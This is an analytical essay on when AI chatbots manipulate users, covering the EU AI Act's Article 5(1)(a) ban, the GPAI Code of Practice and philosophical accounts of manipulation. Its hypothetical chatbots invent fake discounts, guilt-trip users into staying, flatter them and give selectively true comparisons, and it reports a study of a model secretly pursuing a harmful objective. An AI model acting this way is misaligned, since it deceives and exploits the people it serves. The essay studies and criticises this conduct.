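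The word "purposefully" seems to require that a human meant to manipulate, but the European Commission rejects this. A technique can qualify because of what it objectively aims to do, even if nobody designed the system to use it. A model might learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because human raters rewarded replies that used them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, likewise concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. (How far a system can itself have an objective is a separate puzzle.)

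The Commission does not count manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. In its view, a chatbot that makes up a fact by mistake is also not usually deceptive in the relevant sense, provided that the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health. A company whose chatbot regularly invented discounts would find it hard to call this incidental, especially if it had seen the transcripts and done nothing.

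The European Commission asks for a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. An authority can rely on existing scientific knowledge, the circumstances of the case and information about the system's real-life effects. Harm does not count if it comes from outside causes that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control, such as events in a user's own life that make them depressed.

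"Plausible" sounds less demanding than the standard the Court of Justice had set less than three months earlier in *Compass Banca*, which required an effect on the average consumer to be "duly established". The Commission cites that judgment to show that biases can impair people's decisions, but it does not explain how the two standards relate. A company facing a large fine under the AI Act would surely argue that a regulator should need at least as much evidence for an outright ban as for an ordinary consumer case.

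In the guidelines, the European Commission also uses several baselines without choosing between them. For manipulative techniques, it compares people's decisions with those they would have made if the system had not used the techniques. For a deceptive chatbot, the Commission compares people's behaviour with what they would have done without the interaction. When distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, it refers to what people might have decided if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

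These baselines can give different answers about the same user. For the user who would have cancelled with a button but stayed after any friendly chat, the conversation changed the decision, but the lie by itself did not. Under the full-awareness baseline, the user knows the chatbot invented the discount and may well cancel out of annoyance. A company would argue for the baseline on which its chatbot made no difference, and nothing in the guidelines would prevent this.

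The Commission's chatbot examples suggest that it expects these problems to matter less than the harm:

| Chatbot | Commission's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses hidden cues or users' emotional dependency to push harmful purchases | Likely banned if the other conditions hold | Manipulation is part of the design |
| Gives well-being advice and leads users to exercise excessively without rest or water | Banned, even if the provider did not intend it | Serious harm is foreseeable and safeguards are missing |
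| Acts as a companion and is engaging and human-like, without other manipulation | Not banned | Serious harm or unhealthy dependency is not reasonably likely |
| Uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Not banned | Discomfort is temporary and the health benefits are greater |

In the smoking example, the chatbot uses a covert technique to change what people do, and it may well succeed, but the ban does not apply because the chatbot does no significant harm. In the exercise example, the European Commission assumes that some users would not have behaved so dangerously without the chatbot. It then concludes that the ban applies if the chatbot is capable of distorting behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider has failed to take appropriate measures. This approach is much closer to product-safety law than to an inquiry into what any one user would have done.

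### The argument over the threshold

The Commission's 2021 proposal was narrower than the final Act. It covered only subliminal techniques, required that a system use them "in order to" distort behaviour, and counted only physical or psychological harm. Critics said it was unclear and gave too little protection. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, and to cover systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The final text kept both changes, and its preamble recognises financial harm. These changes partly addressed the complaint that a ban on subliminal techniques would not cover ordinary conversation.

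But in the same amendments, Parliament added a requirement that the person make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The original proposal mentioned material distortion but did not explicitly include this requirement. The sentence that widened the range of conduct the ban could cover also gave companies a new point to contest.

The final text still leaves its central terms undefined, so companies and regulators depend on guidelines that a court can disregard. The evidence is also likely to be weakest where harm builds up slowly. The European Commission recognises that psychological harm can accumulate over time and is hard to measure, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. A regulator may have to wait until many users are visibly worse off before it can show that serious harm is likely, and by then the company can attribute the harm to other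 problems in those users' lives.

A more basic objection is that the harm condition doesn't fit the purpose of the ban well. The Commission says the ban is meant to protect people's autonomy as well as their well-being, yet impairing someone's autonomy is prohibited only if significant harm follows or is likely to. If manipulation can be wrong even when it leaves its target better off, as most people seem to think, Article 5(1)(a) covers only its most dangerous forms.

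Defenders of the high threshold can accept this description and still think the rule is right. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and may not market the system at all. The European Commission gives the size of these fines, the highest in the Act, as one reason for authorities to read the bans narrowly. It also stresses that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, and that advertising is not manipulative in itself. A charity's chatbot that describes a hungry child, or a health chatbot that makes a smoker worry about cancer, should not risk a ban just for appealing to people's emotions. Milder manipulation is still subject to consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

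This is a good argument for requiring serious harm, but a weaker one for requiring proof of a changed decision. The harm condition already protects the charity and the health chatbot. The causal requirement adds protection for a company whose chatbot was in use when harm occurred but did not cause it, for example where a user had settled on a dangerous diet before asking for recipes. That protection matters, but a plausible link between the technique and the harm can provide it without proof of what each user would have done.

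### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models on which many chatbots run. Companies that provide the most advanced models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly those with large-scale effects on society. In July 2025 independent experts completed a code that companies can follow to show they are meeting these duties. The European Commission calls the code voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only a few companies, roughly five to fifteen by the drafters' estimate.

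The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation, in essence, as the risk that a model enables someone to strategically distort behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

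The definition does not require that anyone make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It includes beliefs, so a model could pose this risk by changing what voters think about a candidate, even if few of them changed their vote. It also includes persuasion, which Article 5(1)(a) does not prohibit when it is lawful. This breadth is easier to defend here because the consequence is a duty to investigate and manage a risk, rather than an immediate ban. The definition is much narrower than consumer law in scale, however, and one company's lies about a subscription discount would be far too small to meet it.

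According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the Code must always assess. The others are loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each, Samwald and colleagues ask a company to describe how the risk could arise, gather outside information, evaluate the model, and estimate the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must complete the full process before release, report to the Commission's AI Office, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. It also runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, and must reconsider its whole approach if a model's capabilities or propensities change materially.

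The full assessment comes before release, so nobody has to reconstruct a past conversation. Companies are still working out how to assess this risk. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code discussed how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation.

The Code applies to the company that develops the model. Under the Code, that company should consider how others may foreseeably build the model into their products. The Code places no duty on a subscription service that instructs a chatbot to keep customers by any means available, but that service remains subject to Article 5(1)(a) and to consumer law.

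### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have enforced Article 5(1)(a) against a chatbot as of early December 2026. The best-known European investigations of a chatbot that year concerned AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with X's Grok. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July that the European Commission and British and Irish regulators had opened these formal investigations.

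One reason may be that the enforcement system is new. Member states had until August 2025 to name the responsible authorities, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges delays in setting up national governance. The high threshold may also discourage cases, because an authority that can act against a misleading chatbot under consumer law without proving significant harm has little reason to start with a harder claim under the AI Act.

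The amendments also change who would bring a case. Under the revised Article 75, the AI Office is solely responsible for most chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for chatbots that a company builds on someone else's model, as a subscription service usually would, unless the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office can demand information and inspect a company's premises, so for a chatbot from a major developer, it could seek the design documents and internal test results that would show what the company was trying to achieve.

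## Whether manipulation requires a changed decision

Consumer law and Article 5(1)(a) both require a changed decision, or at least the prospect of one. Lawmakers may have had their own reasons for this requirement, or it may follow from what manipulation is. If it does follow, then roughly, A manipulates B only if B makes a decision that B would not have made without A's influence.

The words "only if" make a changed decision a necessary condition, so a single case of manipulation that left the decision unchanged would refute the definition. Whether a changed decision is also sufficient is a separate question. If it were, anyone who changed another person's decision would have manipulated them. Hardly anyone would say so outright, but a researcher who counts the people whose minds a chatbot changed and reports that number as the amount of manipulation is assuming something close to it.

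### Manipulation without a changed decision

In one variant of the renewal case, the chatbot again invents the discount, but the user remembers a similar trick from last year and cancels. The chatbot's conduct is the same as in the original case, yet under the definition it manipulated nobody. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, avoids this result by treating manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray, just as lying is an attempt to make someone believe a falsehood and is still lying if nobody believes it. But this variant is a weak counterexample, because a defender of the definition can call the chatbot's conduct attempted manipulation.

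In another variant, the user had already decided to stay. They like the service and typed "cancel" only to see whether the company would offer them something. If they treat the discount as a bonus, the lie has not affected their decision, and this too is at most an attempt at manipulation. But they might instead start working out the savings, stop thinking about why they liked the service, and stay for the discount. They would then make the same decision they would have made anyway, but for a false reason. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, covers cases like this, where a manipulator gets people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

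These two users would react differently the next morning, when they learn that there is no discount. The one who wanted a bonus would be annoyed but keep the subscription, while the one who stayed for the discount would have to decide again. It would be strange to say that the chatbot only tried to manipulate the second user, since that user acted on the lie.

In the third variant, two businesses influence the same decision. Suppose the user bought the subscription through an app store. The company's chatbot invents a discount, and the store's assistant falsely warns that cancelling will delete the user's saved files. The user believes both and stays, but either lie alone would have been enough to keep them. Each business can therefore truthfully tell a court that its own lie did not change the user's decision. If the definition is correct, neither business manipulated the user, even though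 the user would have left had both been honest.

If a single company had told both lies, the definition would give the right answer, because "A's influence" would include both. It fails when the liars are unrelated. Either lie alone would have counted as manipulation, and it is hard to believe that neither counts just because there were two liars.

### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Philosophers have long had the same trouble with causation in general. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, Lewis thought such dependence was enough for causation but not required for it. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her shot kills the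 dictator, even though the other assassin would have killed him if she had not fired. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts first and stops a backup from producing the same effect.

Lewis dealt with pre-emption by tracing a chain of dependence from cause to effect. The bullet is in the air only because the first assassin took aim. By then the other assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet. This chain connects the first assassin's aim to the death, even though the death does not depend on that aim. No such chain connects the other assassin to the death.

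A company could set up its cancellation process in a similar way. Suppose a human agent watches the chat, ready to plead with anyone who ignores the false discount offer. The user asks how to claim the discount, the agent moves on to another customer, and the user presses "keep". Without the lie, the agent would have stepped in and persuaded the user to stay. But the user's belief in the discount depends on the lie, and once the agent has left, the decision depends on that belief, so on Lewis's account the lie caused the decision. The company's claim that the user would have stayed anyway is true, but it does not show that the lie had no effect.

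The same reasoning applies to the user who had resolved to stay. If their original reasons were no longer part of their thinking when they decided, the decision depended on the false belief, and the lie pre-empted those reasons. If the original reasons still influenced the decision and would have been enough on their own, the decision was overdetermined, meaning that two causes were each sufficient and neither pre-empted the other. The lies from the chatbot and the app store are also a case of overdetermination.

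Lewis's chains do not help with overdetermination. He thought such cases were a poor test of any theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Hitchcock (2007) reports that many other philosophers treat them as counterexamples to the idea that effects must depend on their causes, though he found none of the attempted solutions entirely satisfactory. Andreas and Guenther (2022) give up the but-for test. Roughly, they start from a description of the situation that leaves open whether the effect happens, and ask whether it follows once the cause is added. Each of the two lies meets that condition, since either is enough to make the user stay.

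Northcott, cited in the encyclopedia, argued in 2021 that even pre-emption does not refute the view that causation is counterfactual dependence. A defender of the definition could also count the user's reason as part of the decision. Without the false discount, the user would not have stayed *for the sake of the discount*, so in that sense the decision did change. This rescues the definition, but it then concerns why the user stayed as well as whether they stayed, and a court would have to look at the user's reasoning to apply it.

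Lewis also allowed an effect to depend on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. This suits people who are wavering, since there may be no settled fact about what they would have done. If a user had a 12% chance of staying without the lie and a 30% chance with it, the lie could count as a cause even though they might have stayed anyway. Whether anyone could measure such chances for one person is a separate question. But using chances does not help with backups, because if the agent was waiting to plead, the user's chance of staying might have been just as high without the lie.

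### A changed decision without manipulation

Suppose a user wants to cancel because they think the service won't work on their new phone. The chatbot tells them that it will and links to the instructions. The user follows them, finds that the service works and keeps the subscription. Without the chatbot's message, they would have cancelled, so the message changed their decision, as in the original renewal case. But the chatbot only gave them true and relevant evidence, which they checked for themselves. Noggle calls this counsel. He would say the same of some emotional appeals, such as a vivid description of starving children from someone who sincerely thinks the listener has given the children's suffering too little weight.

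The example works only if the chatbot leaves out nothing important. One of Noggle's own cases of manipulation is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. Similarly, if the company plans to drop support for that phone next month and the chatbot conceals this, the exchange starts to look manipulative. The two versions differ only in this omission. In both, the user makes the same decision and would have left if they had not seen the message.

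A defender can fairly answer that a changed decision was meant only as a necessary condition, and that other conditions separate manipulation from good advice, as they do in consumer law. But then the requirement serves only to exclude influences that left the decision unchanged, and a good definition should include some of those, such as the lie that pre-empted the waiting agent.

### The reply from success and harm

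The best case for keeping the condition rests on three claims:

- "Manipulate" is a success verb, like "persuade" or "cure", so someone who tries and fails has only attempted manipulation.
- Manipulation succeeds by changing what the target decides.
- The law is concerned with harm, and an influence that changes no decision does no harm.

If both claims about success are true, manipulation by definition requires a changed decision. The claim about harm is independent of them. If it is true, a legal rule should require a changed decision even if the definition of manipulation does not.

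Ordinary usage gives some support to treating "manipulate" as a success verb. "The chatbot manipulated her into staying" implies that she stayed, whereas "the chatbot sent her a manipulative message" implies nothing about what she did. Similarly, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that people may call someone manipulative for often trying to manipulate others, but that whether the person has succeeded is, strictly speaking, a separate question. Noggle and the political theorist Gregory Whitfield both treat the attempt as primary, and Whitfield defines an act of manipulation as an intentional attempt of a certain kind.

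A rule can prohibit attempts to manipulate whether or not manipulating someone requires changing their decision, so this disagreement matters less than it seems to. Noggle also gives a practical reason to begin with the attempt, which is that there is little point in prohibiting something if people cannot tell whether they are doing it. A company can find out what its chatbot tells customers, but not what each customer would have done otherwise.

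On Noggle's account, whether someone acts manipulatively depends on what they think the other person ought to believe, want and feel. Outsiders can rarely discover this, so he preferred appeals to conscience over blame and punishment. If a definition of manipulation doesn't require a changed decision, nobody has to prove what the person would otherwise have done, but on an account like Noggle's they would still have to prove intent.

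The claim that success means a changed decision is the weakest of the three. "Deceive" is also a success verb, but a person who ends up with the false belief has been deceived whether or not they act on it. Manipulation might likewise succeed by corrupting someone's reasoning, whatever they then decide. Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as hidden influence that succeeds only if the target is unaware of what the manipulator is doing. They think its basic harm is to the process of deciding rather than the result, and that it occurs even when the manipulator steers people towards goals they chose for themselves.

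Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that this moves too quickly from manipulation to a loss of autonomy. They argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This is a useful warning, because if success means damage to someone's reasoning, the chatbot's messages alone do not prove success. The user's replies can help. Someone who answers the false offer with "how do I claim it before midnight?" reveals a good deal about what they are thinking, though nothing certain about what they would otherwise have done.

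Harm is the most serious reason for putting a changed decision into a legal rule, and it seems to involve a counterfactual. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition from Richens and others, on which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. That counterfactual is about her welfare, not her decision, and an action can affect one without the other. Nine pleas harm a user who still cancels, as they always meant to, by taking up their evening and perhaps upsetting them. The false discount can change a user's decision but leave them no worse off if they enjoy the service.

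A concern with harm is a reason to include a harm condition in the definition of manipulation, and requiring a changed decision is a poor substitute for one. The definition of harm also has a problem with overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the result. If the chatbot and the app store each told a lie that would have kept the user paying, removing only one of the lies would have left the user no better off, so neither lie counts as harmful.

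The argument from harm suits claims for compensation much better than orders to stop a practice, which the Directive allows without proof of loss. Authorities have limited time and should not spend it on tricks that fool nobody, which is a good reason to consider whether a tactic tends to work, as the Directive requires, but not what any particular user would have done. Some laws ban certain tactics whether or not they work.

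### Otherwise than what?

Someone who accepts every step of that reply still has to explain what "without A's influence" means. If a user asks the renewal chatbot to cancel but stays because of the false discount, we can compare what happened with three alternatives.

| Baseline | What this user would have done | Did the false discount change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: the chatbot never answers the request | Waited, given up and stayed subscribed | No |
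| An honest chatbot that mentions a cheaper plan | Switched to the cheaper plan | Not whether to stay, but on what terms |
| A one-click cancel button | Cancelled | Yes |

Taking "without A's influence" to mean the chatbot staying silent may seem natural, but in this case that baseline favors the company most. A person who asks to cancel and gets no reply is still a subscriber, so the company could make its chatbot look harmless by pointing out that its cancellation process would otherwise have been even worse.

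Comparing users with their own starting point does not separate manipulation from helpful information. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as getting someone to do what they were "not initially inclined to do", which fits both the renewal case and the user who learned that the service works on their new phone. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for AI systems generally. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate "natural shifts" instead, meaning how people would have changed without the system. Researchers can at least try to approximate the absence of a recommender. But a subscription needs some way to cancel it, so "no chatbot" has to mean a button, a form, a phone line or something else, and the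 number of customers who stay would differ for each.

To judge what would have happened without an event, Lewis holds the past fixed until just before the event, then makes the smallest change that removes it. The company, the chatbot and the conversation up to the lie therefore all stay as they were. This rules out the argument, in the user's favor, that a company that didn't lie would have been honest, and an honest company would have provided a one-click button. Lewis called such reasoning backtracking, because it changes the past to explain the missing lie.

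But the smallest change to a chatbot's behaviour can be too small for a useful comparison. If a chatbot invents a discount that ends tonight, the nearest alternative might be the same chatbot inventing one that ends tomorrow, and the user would probably have stayed for that too. That would not excuse the original lie. The renewal chatbot has to be compared with an honest one, so that the lie is removed and not replaced with another.

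That is a sensible choice, but to decide what to remove from the conversation, one must already have judged that the false discount is illegitimate and that mentioning a cheaper plan is acceptable. The one-click button involves a further judgement, that people are entitled to leave without having to discuss it. A court or a researcher can make and defend these judgements. But they cannot then use the counterfactual to identify which influences are manipulative, because they had to decide that before they could choose the baseline.

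The definition is still right that influence is causal. If the app crashes before the false discount appears on the screen, the chatbot has produced a lie but has not influenced anyone. A chatbot has manipulated a user only if its message affected the user's thinking. This is also a counterfactual claim, but it is often far easier to establish than a claim about the final decision. It is easy to establish for the false discount, because the user would hardly have believed in a nonexistent discount if the chatbot had not mentioned it. It may be hard to establish for a plea that plays on guilt, since the user may have felt guilty already.

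## What in an exchange makes it manipulative

If a changed decision cannot settle whether a chatbot manipulated someone, the answer has to come from the exchange itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of distinguishing manipulative influence from every other kind the "identification question." Most answers describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The encyclopedia treats hidden influence as a version of bypassing reason, but it has been influential enough to discuss separately here.

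Six cases are useful for comparing these answers:

- **False discount.** In the renewal case, the chatbot invents a discount that ends tonight.
- **Open guilt trip.** A user tells a companion chatbot that they are going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely all night and that a real friend would stay. It makes no secret of wanting the user to keep talking.
- **Disclosed nudge.** A cancellation chatbot lists "keep my plan" above "cancel", with a note explaining that the company put it there because people often pick the top option.
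- **Vivid warning.** A stop-smoking chatbot describes, accurately and in detail, how a person with emphysema struggles to climb the stairs.
- **Welcome flattery.** A chatbot tells a user that their rather ordinary poems are remarkable, then mentions the premium plan. The user suspects that the praise is overdone and enjoys it anyway.
- **Selected truth.** A user says that a rival service is cheaper. The chatbot replies, truthfully, that the rival raised its prices last month, but leaves out that the rival still costs half as much.

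Most people would probably call the false discount, the guilt trip and the selected truth manipulative, and would not object to the vivid warning. The nudge and the flattery are less clear. A good definition should fit the clear cases and help decide the unclear ones.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting them. They reason that people can allow for an influence once they know about it, as a shopper allows for a salesman's commission. Someone who discovers a hidden influence afterwards feels "played".

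The false discount fits this definition. The user knows that the company wants to keep them and that the discount is an inducement, but not that the discount doesn't exist. Susser and colleagues count planting a false belief as one way of influencing someone covertly. The selected truth fits too, since the user can't see what the chatbot left out. So does the real discount that a chatbot offers only to users who seem anxious about money, because those users don't know why they received the offer.

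The guilt trip is much harder to fit in. The encyclopedia points out that people can hardly fail to notice guilt trips, nagging or peer pressure. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, also mentions unconcealed emotional manipulation, in which the target sometimes actively cooperates. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually an attempt at covert influence that the manipulator failed to hide. But the companion chatbot hides nothing, and a user can see exactly what it is doing, feel guilty anyway and stay up, because knowing about an influence doesn't always make it possible to set it aside.

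Experiments give the hidden-influence account some support. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that labelled the model's manipulative tactics and revealed its hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without it. In earlier interviews about a prototype, one participant said they could sense a push from the model but couldn't say how it worked, and that the labels made it "more apparent".

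Exposing an influence can evidently weaken it. But the interface also explained how the tactics might do harm, so participants learned both how the model was influencing them and that they should distrust it. The same paper cites older research in which people recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Concealment seems to make manipulation more effective, but this doesn't show that manipulation consists of concealment.

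A definition that treats manipulation as hidden influence must also say how much has to be hidden. Sunstein raises this question about the graphic warnings on cigarette packs. Most smokers know that the pictures are meant to frighten them, but few could explain why a picture frightens more than a sentence. If that counts as hidden, nearly every influence is hidden. It seems more sensible to count an influence as open if people have a rough idea of what it is for and how it works. By that standard, neither a vivid warning nor a disclosed nudge is covert. Susser and colleagues draw a similar line. They accept nutrition labels but find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the placement is meant to work outside diners' awareness.

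### Bypassing reason and making it worse

Taken literally, "bypassing reason" means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would do this if they worked as well as people imagine. On this reading, chatbots hardly ever manipulate anyone, because users read the messages and think about them, and even the false discount would not count.

A looser reading, which counts every influence that works by something other than reasons, is far too broad. It would include a vivid warning to a smoker who already knows the facts. The encyclopedia's other innocent examples are asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct, and dressing up for a job interview, where smart clothes on one occasion are little evidence of what a person is like at work. One could respond by treating suitable emotions as part of reasoning, so that fear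 of emphysema is a rational response to the risk of it. But then the definition has to specify which emotional appeals are suitable, and that is close to what it was supposed to explain.

The better versions of this account describe damage to reasoning. Jason Hanna writes of non-rational influence that affects deliberation "for the worse". Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators use a person's ability to reason to interfere with that person's efforts to respond to their reasons. This describes the false discount well. The company relies on the user to compare two prices and sensibly prefer the lower one, so a customer who couldn't compare them would be harder to fool.

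This version needs to specify which reasons matter. The encyclopedia lists several candidates, including moral reasons, reasons of self-interest and reasons as they appear to the person. The user who stays up with the companion chatbot has a reason to sleep, but may also feel they have a reason not to be unkind to something they are fond of. Whether the guilt trip made their reasoning worse depends on how much weight the second reason deserves, which the definition doesn't specify.

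### Trickery

Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when a person dwells on one thing although another matters more to the choice. Claudia Mills similarly argues that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones.

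This account handles selective truth-telling better than a ban on lying would. Everything the chatbot said about the rival was true, but it drew the user's attention to last month's price rise and away from the price itself. The account also explains why the vivid warning is acceptable. Emphysema is frightening, and a smoker is right to fear it. If the chatbot told someone who had smoked one cigarette at a party that they would soon be unable to climb stairs, the fear would be out of proportion to the danger and the message would be manipulative.

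The definition depends on who sets the ideals. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own ideals, which raises separate questions about intent. Others use an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill (2014) thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her own definition also requires that the person fall short in ways that are typically against their self-interest, or probably so in the present context. That requirement could exempt a chatbot that exaggerates the dangers of smoking, if this sort of misplaced fear usually does people good. Noggle's definition has no such exemption for a chatbot developer who knew the fear was excessive.

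Trickery accounts have difficulty with nagging and charm. A user who refuses eight pleas to stay and gives in to the ninth may understand the situation perfectly well. The encyclopedia suggests extending the account to cover this case, using Michael Cholbi's observation that wearing down people's resistance can leave them with intentions that don't reflect what they value. It is less clear how to extend it to the flattery, since a user who sees through the praise gains no false belief about their poems, and there is nothing faulty about enjoying a compliment.

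### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced the drug is the best choice but takes it because refusing is awkward and might spoil the relationship. The doctor did not coerce him, since he could have refused, but she did not persuade him with reasons either. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases between coercion and persuasion as manipulation.

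The companion chatbot does much the same thing by making it unpleasant to leave. So does the renewal chatbot when it pleads nine times, since each plea makes it harder to persist. However, the account does not cover the selected truth, which puts no pressure on anybody. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

Pressure is also a matter of degree, and much of it is legitimate, such as a real deadline for a customer or a "please" from a friend. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only if the person applying it aims at a weakness they believe will make the other person unable to resist. This would exclude an ordinary deadline but include a plea that a chatbot makes only to users who have said they hate letting people down.

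### Comparing the verdicts

Applied to the six cases, the accounts give these results:

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason entirely | Making reasoning worse | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False discount | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the deadline |
| Open guilt trip | No | No | If guilt displaces better reasons | If the guilt is misplaced | Yes |
| Disclosed nudge | No | If position works automatically | Slightly, if at all | No | No |
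| Vivid warning | No | No | No | No, if the fear fits the danger | No |
| Welcome flattery | If the user misses its purpose | No | If it affects the purchase | If the user believes it | No |
| Selected truth | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the columns gives a plain "yes" for all three clearly manipulative cases. One remedy is to combine two columns and call an influence manipulative if it involves either trickery or pressure. Rudinow's final definition takes this form, requiring either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It covers the three clear cases and doesn't count the vivid warning as manipulative. But joining two criteria with "or" doesn't explain what a lie about a discount and an open plea for company have in common.

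Noggle's 2025 book argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, a view called the Mistake Account. Trickery produces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when a user who knows they should sleep stays up because they feel bad about leaving. Cohen doubts that pressure always works this way, and exceptions are easy to imagine. A user might reasonably conclude that ten more minutes of chat would be less unpleasant than going to bed feeling guilty, in which case the pressure would have worked without inducing a mistake.

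Cohen's own 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, gives up the search for a strict definition and treats manipulation as a cluster of similar cases, linked by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. An influence is closer to the central cases if, for example, it exploits psychological weaknesses, isn't transparent, has effects the person doesn't want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. The flattery then counts as manipulation to some degree. That matters less on Cohen's view than on most others, because he thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad and that much of it makes social life easier.

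A cluster needs a boundary for legal purposes, because a regulator can't fine a company just for resembling a manipulator. Sunstein (2025) also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but argues that an approximate one is good enough for the legal right he proposes against certain forms of manipulation. Barnhill (2022) similarly suggests identifying the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. This is sensible advice for chatbots, because it is easier to check whether a chatbot invented a discount or used guilt to keep someone awake than whether it manipulated them.

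### Mechanisms that show up in the output

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, turned this philosophy into a list of things to look for. They define a model's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- The model communicates it in a manner likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change" their behaviours, beliefs or preferences.
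- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information.
- It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making.

Daniel Susser co-wrote the paper, yet its definition requires neither secrecy nor intention. The definition also includes the word "reinforce", so a false discount that strengthens a user's existing preference to stay could meet all three conditions.

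El-Sayed and colleagues separate *process harm*, which manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm too. A chatbot that gives good reasons to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They focus on process partly because outcomes depend heavily on the individual and have many other causes. They also argue that people agree more widely about the wrongness of manipulative methods than about which outcomes are harmful.

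They reviewed research on persuasion and held workshops with academics from several fields, then grouped what they found into six mechanisms. Each has features that a developer can look for, and they ranked the mechanisms by risk of process harm:

| Mechanism | Examples of features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human, false authority | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, threats, illusory rewards | Higher |
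| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks, claims of a relationship | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, anchoring, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to mood or personality | Lower |

Five of the six test cases clearly fit here. The false discount is an illusory reward, and the guilt trip combines guilt with a claim of a relationship. The nudge and the selected truth both alter the choice environment, and flattery has its own entry. The vivid warning is harder to place, because El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, and an accurate description does neither. But fearmongering is only one example of a broader feature, stimulating negative emotions, and someone who searched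 transcripts for that feature would flag the warning.

Finding one of the listed features in a conversation does not establish manipulation. Politeness is on the list because it builds rapport, but rapport also makes people more receptive to good arguments. El-Sayed and colleagues say that personalisation does little harm to reasoning by itself, though it can make other techniques more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people. A developer also has to apply the definition and ask whether the flattery in a particular conversation exploited a bias or misrepresented something.

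The ranking is open to question too, as its creators admit. Cherry-picking sits in the intermediate group with defaults, while false claims of expertise are in the highest. Yet cherry-picked facts might mislead a user as badly as a lie about the rival's price. Cherry-picking may rank lower because choosing some facts over others is unavoidable and often harmless, so the category as a whole carries less risk than its worst cases.

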